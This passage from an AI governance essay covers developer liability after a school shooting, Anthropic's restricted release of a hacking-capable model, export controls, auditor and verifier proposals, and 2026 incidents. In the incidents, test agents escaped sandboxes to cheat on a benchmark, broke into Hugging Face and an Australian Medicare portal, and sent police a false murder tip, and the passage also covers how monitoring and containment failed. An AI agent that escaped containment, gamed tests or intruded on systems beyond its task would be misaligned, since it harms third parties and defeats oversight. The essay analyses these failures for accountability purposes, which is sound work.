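Once a developer has a duty of care, a court has to decide how much care was enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary standards already have some legal force because courts can use them to decide this. If a developer omits a precaution recommended in the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, a plaintiff can present the omission as evidence of carelessness.

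Doing what other companies do is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case, tugboats lost their cargo in a storm that working radio receivers might have helped them avoid. Few tugs carried radios, but the court still found the owner at fault, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. This matters especially for a dominant developer, because its own habits may make up most of the industry's practice, and it could otherwise excuse its conduct by showing that it always acts that way.

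Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, later turned this type of comparison into a formula. In its usual modern form, leaving out a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose that software that recognizes returning banned users costs $2 million a year and prevents one death every two years on average. If a court valued a life at $10 million, the software would be worth $5 million a year, and the developer would be careless to do without it. For a developer with a hundredth of the users, the same software would prevent one death every 200 years and be worth only $50,000 a year, so that developer could reasonably leave it out. These figures are invented, and juries seldom make such calculations, but the reasoning shows why a court might expect more precautions from a dominant developer than from a small one.

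A developer's published policy can also become evidence. If staff ignore the company's own threshold for a referral, a jury may well conclude that they were careless. Even if staff follow it, the jury can still find that the threshold was too high. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says the June 2025 account did not show an "imminent and credible" risk, a test the company chose itself.

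OpenAI's newer criteria might also count against it. American courts generally do not accept safety improvements made after an injury as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making them. But the rule does not cover changes made before the injury, and O'Leary's letter suggests that OpenAI began relaxing its criteria before the shooting. The plaintiffs could then ask why nobody had applied the new criteria to the old account.

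Using policies in this way may encourage companies to promise less. A cautious lawyer would prefer Anthropic's noncommittal wording.

### Where liability falls short

Courts mostly act after the harm. The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge in March, according to Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026), and nine months later it was still undecided whether OpenAI had owed a duty. A plaintiff who knows about a danger can request an emergency order before trial, as a woman suing OpenAI under the name Jane Doe did in San Francisco in April (Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026)). The families in Tumbler Ridge did not know about the danger, so they could not have requested one.

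Causation is another obstacle. British Columbia's lawyers write that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", but plaintiffs in a civil case generally have to show that the call more likely than not would have prevented it. According to Infobae, OpenAI's lawyers point out that from November 2025 Van Rootselaar's use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three. The police had also known about her for some time, so a jury may doubt that one more warning would have changed what they did.

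This all-or-nothing standard can leave a careless developer paying far too little. Suppose a developer negligently fails to warn the police of ten attacks, and each warning would have had a 30 percent chance of preventing the attack. On average, warnings would have stopped three attacks, but no family can prove that theirs was one of them, so the developer pays nothing. If the chance were 60 percent, the developer would pay for all ten, including about four that would have happened anyway.

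A court also needs a defendant and evidence within its reach. OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge cases moved to Canada because a Californian court cannot summon the police officers, doctors and school officials who could testify about causation (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). British Columbia wants the cases heard in California, where it says OpenAI learned of the danger. Judge Corley was due to hear the dispute on December 17. Canadian courts can hear at least some cases against the company. Ontario's Court of Appeal has let news publishers sue it there for copyright infringement, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). If the shooter had used an anonymous developer's open-weight model, the plaintiffs might have had nobody to sue in either country.

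A company that loses a lawsuit may still be unable to pay for a very large disaster. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for American nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry, which helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage itself. Even without a statute, a developer's assets similarly limit what it can pay. Once the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns, a worse disaster would cost it nothing more, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to take care.

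Finally, a court order binds only the parties to the case. If the Gebala plaintiffs get the order they want, OpenAI will have to do more to keep banned users out, but those users can open accounts with another developer. Other companies may adopt the same precaution for fear of similar lawsuits, but nobody checks that they do. A settlement has even less effect on the rest of the industry, because it usually creates no precedent. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed 30 new lawsuits in September on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). If the mediation had succeeded, the families might have received money sooner, but other developers would have learned little about their own duties.

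### Whether liability counts as a governing order

A working liability system partly governs AI developers even where no AI law applies. Courts hear complaints and can enforce judgments against a company however dominant it is, so the company is not the only judge of its own conduct. Governments can also sue. Oregon sued OpenAI in November for at least $2 billion over harm to children, relying on the state's trade practices law and on general claims such as negligence and public nuisance, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

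But courts make rules only when cases reach them, and they cannot inspect a company that nobody has sued. Legislatures can clarify some duties in advance. Canada's government introduced a bill in June to make chatbot providers liable for harms, as McLauchlan reported in *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide* (2026). Such a law could spare plaintiffs the argument about therapists and bystanders, but someone would still have to set safety rules for the whole industry and check that companies follow them.

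The courts can do little for the bookkeeper. She has lost nothing herself, so she cannot sue a developer that ignores her letter. The clinic could sue if it paid the extortionist, but negligence law usually doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial losses. Its best claim would be against the colleague, if he still had the money.

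## Deciding who may use a dangerous capability, and who checks the decision

Lawsuits come after the harm, but a developer can sometimes prevent it by keeping a dangerous capability away from most people. In a restricted release, the developer makes a model, or some of its capabilities, available only to users it has chosen. A developer wouldn't restrict a model just because it can write a threatening letter to a dental clinic, but it might restrict one that can break into the clinic's computers on its own. Anthropic had such a model in the spring of 2026.

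In a restricted release, the developer first tests the model and compares the results with a threshold it set itself. If the model is too dangerous, the developer withholds it from the public, gives access to a few trusted users and admits more later. The developer makes all these decisions unless somebody else has the power to intervene.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

Before announcing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent several weeks using it to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it. The model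 also combined several flaws in Linux so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. It did nearly all this work without human guidance.

These are a company's claims about its own product, but Anthropic says the software's maintainers have fixed the flaws in these three examples, and the maintainers could easily deny this if it were untrue. The model also finished the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range that month, which is independent evidence of its skill.

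The threshold is harder for outsiders to examine. Anthropic's general rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) describes the policy as a system of capability thresholds, risk reports and executive approval, with external review in some cases. The announcement of Mythos Preview compares the model with Anthropic's next-best one on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, but gives no score above which the company would withhold a model. A developer can also change its own rules. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

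Anthropic withheld the whole model because its hacking skill came from its general ability to write and reason about code. People who only wanted help with ordinary programming therefore couldn't use it either. The company planned to develop safeguards that would block the most dangerous outputs, and to test them first on a less capable model.

### The first users

On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for selected users, with eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

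The criterion was sensible, because one repair to a web browser protects everyone who uses it. Suppose a firm of six people wrote the dental clinic's appointment program. That firm would not have qualified. The clinic would still be safer once Microsoft and the Linux Foundation had repaired the software that the program runs on, but any flaws in the program itself would remain.

Anthropic applied the criterion alone, though, and had business ties to some of the organizations it chose. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Anyone applying the criterion would probably have chosen them, since so much of the world runs on their software, but a public body making the same choice would normally have to give its reasons and hear complaints from the organizations it left out.

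Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million for each organization if it divided them equally. Credits for its own product cost the company less than the same amount in cash. After using them up, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output, so the programme could also win Anthropic some large customers. Its $4 million in cash went to open-source security groups and the Apache Software Foundation. Still, volunteers who maintain free software could hardly have paid for this work, which also benefits many other people.

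### The reported unauthorized access

The restriction may have failed on its first day. A few people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement and then used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped them. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that the problem extended further (The Next Web, 2026).

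The group apparently did no damage, but Anthropic had restricted the model to prevent this kind of access. A restricted release depends on everyone who holds a password, including people at other companies whom the developer has never met. Suppose each organization gives 200 people access, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the model or letting an outsider in. With 50 organizations, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 63 percent, and with 120 it is about 91 percent. If the 120 organizations admit only 20 people each, the chance falls to about 21 percent. These figures are invented, but the comparison is a reason for a developer to worry at least as much about how many people each partner lets in as about how many partners it has.

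### Public authorities that had to ask

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks and power plants from cyberattacks, still lacked access to Mythos two weeks after its launch. The National Security Agency was using the model, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly evaluating it, and the Treasury was negotiating for access. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities, and it is not clear who was responsible for the delay. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff and may have been slow to ask.

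CISA got full access in June, about two months after the launch, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Even then, the White House had not given the agency clear guidance on how to use the model.

By the end of April, the US government was also influencing who else could join the programme. The White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to admit about 70 more companies, for a total of roughly 120. It objected because of security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new participants with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that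 Anthropic extended the programme in June to 150 more companies in 15 countries. Each company first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

To get access to Claude Mythos, European authorities had to persuade both Anthropic and the US government. In late May, European Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access (Bloomberg, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). Anthropic held that it needed clearance from Washington before giving the model to any foreign government (Quartz, 2026). It then agreed to give access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which would have been the first EU body to have it (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). A month later, the Commission confirmed that ENISA still did not have access (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over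 Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI in May about access to a model with skills similar to those of Anthropic's. If Anthropic had been a year ahead of everyone else, the Commission would have had no such alternative.

### Washington's eighteen-day ban

ENISA's invitation stalled because the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12 to stop foreign nationals from using two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It reportedly had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time.

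The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30 (both dates are from Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic then restored global access to Fable 5. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls this a fragile truce.

Just Security's April essay on Mythos claimed that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model widely. The June order suggests that this was too strong, at least for the United States. Ordinary export control law was enough to take two AI models off the market within a day.

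But export controls are a poor way to decide who may use a dangerous capability. They restrict access by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone is dangerous. Under the order, a company that could check nationalities could have kept serving criminals in the United States. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the vetted organizations that were using it for defence.

### How OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra

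OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and handled it differently. On September 1, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI began a wider rollout that was to reach paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

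Anthropic had withheld an entire model, Mythos Preview, from everyone except its partners, while OpenAI released its model but had it refuse requests for one capability. OpenAI's approach lets far more people use the model's harmless abilities, but it also gives far more people a chance to get around the refusals. Anyone who wanted to use Mythos Preview needed a partner's account. The better choice depends mainly on how well the refusals work. The developer knows this best but has a commercial reason to overestimate it.

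OpenAI had named its threshold in advance, so outsiders could at least see when the model crossed it. Crossing it led to restrictions but did not prevent the release. OpenAI also decided how strict those restrictions should be. According to its own *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it plans to relax some of them through a programme called Daybreak.

### Who should have the last word

The case for letting the developer decide is that it learns of the danger first. Its staff know how they trained and tested the model, and they can withhold it before anyone else knows it exists. Launch partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks when the public learned of it. A regulator that had to discover the danger independently would probably have acted too late.

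Being the first to see a danger is a good reason to let the developer act at once, but a weaker reason to give it the final say. Similarly, a doctor who finds the first case of a new disease should isolate the patient without waiting for permission, but that does not mean she should decide which hospitals get the vaccine.

Wang objects to giving AI providers the final say because they would have "authority without consequence". The argument is mostly about businesses that let AI systems act for them, for instance by changing the business's software or sending its data to a supplier. The provider knows the model, but not the business's contracts, its regulators or how much damage a mistake would do. Wang concludes that the business should decide whether the action goes ahead, because the business will have to answer for it.

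Wang rightly does not extend this conclusion to the release of dangerous capabilities, accepting that developers should have strong authority over it. A business that lets an AI agent change its software will suffer if the change goes wrong, so it has a reason to be careful. But when a criminal uses Mythos to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers. Letting each user decide would therefore give authority to the people most likely to abuse it, while others bore the consequences.

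The phrase still fits part of the developer's position. If Anthropic leaves a power company out of Glasswing and an attacker exploits a flaw that Mythos would have found, the power company and its customers bear the loss. The developer can reply that it would lose business and reputation too, but only if people connect the attack with its decision. They rarely will, because nobody can tell which flaws the power company would have found with Mythos.

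A Just Security essay accepts that Anthropic's choice was reasonable but objects to the company having the authority to make it. It argues that the public was "relieved—rather than protected", because the next company with such a model might release it to everyone. The essay proposes letting regulators test a model before its broad release and stop the release if the model crosses a threshold fixed in advance. It considers California's definition of catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, a reasonable threshold. Governments could enforce such rules through the supply of advanced chips, which only a few companies make.

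A defender of developers could answer that governments have not shown they would decide better. The agency responsible for cyber defence was short of staff and had no access to the model for two months, and the June order was crude. This criticism of the American government in 2026 is fair, but it does not make the next developer more careful than the last, and it is also a reason to give regulators money, experts and clear rules.

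A larger gap in the proposal is that the regulator would get involved only when a developer wanted to make its model broadly available. It would have had no part in Project Glasswing, where the important decisions were which organizations to give access to and how to secure that access.

Anthropic does not claim the final say. *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (EIN Presswire, June 2026) quoted the company as wanting the government to be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. According to Wang's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that month for technical tests and audits, with power to block or reverse a release that fails them. This leaves open who should decide until such a statute exists.

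The most defensible arrangement would let a developer withhold a model on its own authority but require someone else's agreement to release one above the threshold. A mistaken refusal can do harm, especially if it leaves defenders without a tool they need, but the developer can correct it the next day. The developer may be unable to undo a mistaken release, particularly if it has published the model's weights or attackers have already used the model.

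### Evaluators and auditors whom the company lets in

In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing third-party evaluators inside frontier developers. Anthropic committed to doing so whether or not others did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

Evaluators who work inside a company could learn of a dangerous capability while the model is still in testing, long before an annual auditor would. They could also notice if managers changed a threshold shortly before a model was due to cross it. But the developer lets them in voluntarily, and no law gives them power to stop a release. Their influence would depend on whether they could go to the government or the public without the company's permission, because evaluators who have to clear every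 statement with the developer are not a much better check than employees.

The White House Accord, the voluntary agreement from September, provides for an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor normally checks whether a company follows its internal controls. If those controls set the threshold for hacking skill too high, the company could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

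The board committee could in principle do more, since a company's board can overrule its chief executive. It might refuse to approve a release until safeguards improved. However, its members are also responsible for the company's commercial success, and delaying a release can cost a lot of money.

### Verifiers with a government licence

Another proposal would have government-licensed private organizations check developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has developed this idea as "regulatory markets". The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision, which Fathom, a nonprofit, turned into model legislation.

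Under the proposal, the government decides what results it wants, such as a low risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. It then licenses several independent verification organizations (IVOs), which compete to check whether developers achieve those results. The IVOs design and run the tests. The government can revoke the licence of any IVO that proves misleading, out of date or too close to the companies it checks.

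Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, argue that this arrangement makes up for governments' lack of technical knowledge and companies' lack of democratic authority to decide which risks the public should accept. They compare it with American stockbroking, where a private body regulates thousands of firms under the supervision of a federal agency. Freedman runs Fathom, so he has an interest in the proposal.

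The main objection, which LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises, is that under most current proposals the developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Suppose one of three licensed verifiers insists on three more weeks of tests before it will approve a model. The developer can hire one of the others next time, so the strictest verifier can lose customers even if no one takes a bribe.

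The threat of losing a licence can keep verifiers honest only if the government can recognize lenient tests, and the proposal exists largely because governments lack the knowledge to do so. A simpler remedy would be for the government to assign verifiers to developers and collect the fees itself. Verifiers could still compete for licences, but they could no longer win business by being lenient with developers.

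LawAI prefers mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to look closely. Where insurance is compulsory, it can also keep a model off the market by refusing to cover it. Hadfield and Freedman object that insurers cannot set a price for AI risks until the law makes clear who is liable for what. No court has yet decided, for example, whether OpenAI even owed the Tumbler Ridge victims a duty. In the largest disasters, an insurer would run out of money, just as a developer would.

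### Shields from liability and California's SB 813

Developers need a reason to submit to voluntary verification, and several proposals offer them protection in court. An Ohio bill that Hadfield and Freedman describe would have courts presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. A pilot scheme in Connecticut allows up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certification helps a developer in court but does not fully protect it.

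Such a shield makes the problem of lenient verifiers worse. If an IVO approves a dangerous model and someone gets hurt, the victim may be unable to recover damages from the developer, even if it was careless. Under LawAI's scheme, by contrast, an insurer that misjudged the risk would have to pay for the resulting harm.

California's SB 813, which began as a bill of this type, became law as Chapter 179 of the state's laws for 2026. The legislature's record, as copied in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), shows that the Assembly passed it 67 to 6 on August 30 and Governor Newsom signed it on September 9. LawAI's essay describes the bill as having failed this session, which the record contradicts.

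In an early version of the bill, the state attorney general would have accredited private bodies, and a developer they certified would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that later versions dropped this shield. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can therefore show the audit to a jury, and the plaintiff can argue that the auditors tested the wrong things.

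A state agency will designate the IVOs under the new law. A developer may pay its IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and, from 2029, requires them to register with the state. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer can still choose the IVO it expects to be most lenient.

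California's new AI laws do not require a developer to hire an independent auditor. A developer can still assess its own work unless another law requires an audit, although one of the sponsors, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that industry should not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. It also reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills because it feared a patchwork of standards.

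On September 18, Newsom ordered California to meet some of the deadlines about a year early and raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Evaluators with a state designation and a legal right to be there would be much harder for a company to dismiss than ones it had invited.

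### Which checks can stop a release

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a check more powerful than any verifier. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose how they trained and tested them and what risks they know of. Business customers could buy only registered models. If one developer reported a dangerous capability that its competitors had not yet looked for, the government could suspend the registration of every model likely to have it, and customers would have to stop using those models. This would also affect foreign developers, because their American customers would have to check the register.

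The table compares this proposal with the other checks. Where the payment terms are not public, it gives the likeliest arrangement.

| Check | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it sees | Can it say no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI | Developer | Probably the developer | Work inside the company | No legal power |
| External auditor, White House Accord | Developer | Probably the developer | Internal controls | No |
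| Board committee, White House Accord | Developer's board | Developer | Compliance with the accord | Only if the board lets it |
| IVO, SB 813 | State designates it; developer chooses whether to hire it | Usually the developer | Whatever the audit covers | No |
| IVO, FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Licensed; developer hires it | Developer | Risk management | No, but it reports to federal officials |
| Insurer, LawAI's proposal | Developer chooses it | Developer, through premiums | What it asks to see before offering cover | Yes, by refusing cover |
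| Model register, Hadfield's proposal | Government | Probably the government | Training, tests and known risks | Yes, by suspending registration |
| Export controls, in force | Government | Government | What officials already know or can find out | Yes, for foreign users |

Export controls are the only existing check in the United States with legal power to stop a release, and they were not designed for this purpose. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act's original text would be another, and an IVO's report might give the Secretary of Commerce the evidence to use it.

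### Who gets in when access is limited

Most of these checks are meant to catch a developer that releases too much. A developer can also do harm by giving too little access, or by giving it to the wrong organizations. An auditor who finds that access to a model is securely restricted has no reason to ask whether CISA should be allowed to use it.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be the best place for large security projects like this one. Such a body could publish its criteria, hear from organizations that were denied access, and give public defenders priority. The EU has started to plan for something similar. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reported that Lucilla Sioli, director of the EU's AI Office, described a cybersecurity action plan as a blueprint for organizing access to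 models, including choosing trusted users.

For now, developers still choose who gets access. On October 6, Anthropic replaced its single list with three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. The six-person firm behind the clinic's appointment program can now apply, which it could not do in April, but Anthropic still decides whether it qualifies.

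## Answering for harm done by the developer's own systems

A developer that restricts outside access to a dangerous model still runs the model itself, sometimes with safeguards switched off to test everything it can do. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers. No user had asked them to, so these were safety failures rather than misuse.

Suppose an AI agent, a model that works through long tasks on its own, breaks into the dental clinic's appointment system during such a test. The clinic may notice an intruder but probably can't tell who sent it, because the developer has the agent's logs. Even if the clinic guesses right, it has to take its complaint to the company that caused the problem.

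When its agent causes harm, the company has to notice what the agent did, contain it, tell the people affected, investigate, repair the damage and publish an account. Doing this properly may expose the company to lawsuits and delay its next model.

### Four cases from 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on the benchmark. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code.

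A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read some non-public files, though OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent saw patient records. Most of the dates come from emails that the Australian government later released, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order. The public heard about the breach in late September, a few days before AsiaOne published *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026).

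Lemieux and Abouzeid describe four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models during hacking exercises that a partner company built. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst of the four, a model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm's database. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests behind the first three disclosures went back to April.

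In the last case, which involved no break-in, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The model was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that its instructions prohibited logging in and buying things but did not rule out submitting forms. The police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the same dates as the Pulse of NH report.

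The numbers in parentheses are days since the incident began.

| Incident | Began | Developer found out | Victim told | Made public | Who noticed first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 (9) | July 20 (9) | July 16 by Hugging Face (5); July 21 by OpenAI (10) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | June 19, Australian time | By August 12 (54) | September 10 (83) | Late September (about 98) | OpenAI | Information Age, AsiaOne |
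| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April | By July 30 | Unclear | July 30 (at least 91 for the earliest) | Anthropic | Anadolu Agency, Lemieux and Abouzeid |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | Unclear | Between July 30 and September 9 | Unclear | September 9 | Anthropic | Lemieux and Abouzeid |
| False tip in Philadelphia | July 18 | September 28 (72) | October 7 (81) | October 9 (83) | Anthropic | Hindustan Times, The Pulse of NH |

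The Medicare delay was 83 days, measured in a single time zone. Counting from the American date of the break-in, June 18, to the Australian date of OpenAI's email gives 84.

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but nearly all of that delay was in detecting. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited at least 29 days to report the break-in after its security team had documented it. Companies need better monitoring to find incidents sooner, but OpenAI already knew about the break-in and could have reported it earlier by email.

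### Who noticed

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, using AI software that looks for suspicious patterns in its security records. It told law enforcement and published a notice on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

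On July 19, an internal alarm went off at OpenAI because agents in a later test had started taking over the company's internal systems. The earlier attack on Hugging Face had not triggered it, but staff investigating the alarm found stolen Hugging Face credentials. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to learn that the attack had come from its own systems. Press coverage, such as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, puts the delay at roughly ten days, though by OpenAI's dates it was nine.

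Few victims are as well equipped as Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an October hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In Philadelphia, a spam filter caught the false tip, so no investigator had reason to ask who sent it. A dental clinic would be in the same position. Victims like these have almost no protection unless the developer is willing to search its own records and admit what it finds.

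OpenAI and Anthropic have searched their records for such incidents, but incompletely. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to review old test runs, and that review uncovered the Medicare breach. Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of its four break-ins. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public account to mention "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials. By October 6, it had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records.

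Outsiders have also discovered some incidents. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, used the public records of a website-scanning service to trace agents that had probed data providers for weaknesses. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, its findings moved the earliest known activity of this kind from May to March. Transluce documented three attempted break-ins, none of which succeeded. One target was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which the Medicare agent also tried before it moved on to the portal. Transluce could trace the agents only because they had left records on a public website, and an outsider looking for the false tip in Philadelphia would have found no such records.

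### Containing the agents

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face attack. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through a shared store of software packages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using the same store to get around the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

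A week later the agents' activity overloaded the store, and on July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, closed the paths the agents had used and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. On July 8 agents were back on the internet through a previously unknown flaw.

Each decision is understandable on its own. The first warnings concerned odd behaviour inside a test, the tests were meant to provoke hacking, and the repair fixed the flaw OpenAI had found. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant. But the victim had no part in any of these decisions, and the people making them worked for the company that wanted the test results. An outsider with the power to stop the tests would have had less to lose by stopping them on June 27.

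OpenAI acted much faster once it took the problem seriously. On July 19 it began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and by July 25 it had shut down the main research model involved. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that it now requires responders to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes. They also relay OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI was not running that monitoring during the test, although it was using comparable protections for customers.

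### Telling the people affected

OpenAI sent its notice about Medicare at 2:42 a.m. Australian time, to an email address the public uses to report security problems. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator did not hear of it for nine days.

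Some of that delay was the Australian government's own fault. But OpenAI had written to the agency much as a helpful researcher would, even though its own agent had broken in. Kwon later said staff had thought of the break-in as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). OpenAI had promised Canadian police a direct contact after Tumbler Ridge, and a government whose computers its agent had entered could reasonably expect at least a phone call.

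Kwon said OpenAI stayed silent in the earlier weeks because it wanted to understand the facts first. This is a reasonable concern, since a company that has just started searching billions of test runs will make mistakes, and a false alarm can waste a security team's time. But the victim has its own records and can help establish the facts, and it may have a vulnerability to fix. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, 88 days after the break-in, and a criminal might also have found it before then.

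On July 6, only a day after discovering that agents had taken over the software store, OpenAI told the store's developer about the flaw they had used. Security researchers have had decades to develop habits for reporting flaws in other people's software, but AI developers had none for reporting what their own agents had done, so OpenAI had to invent a standard. Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies victims immediately, even if it has only partial information, and that it told the government of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours.

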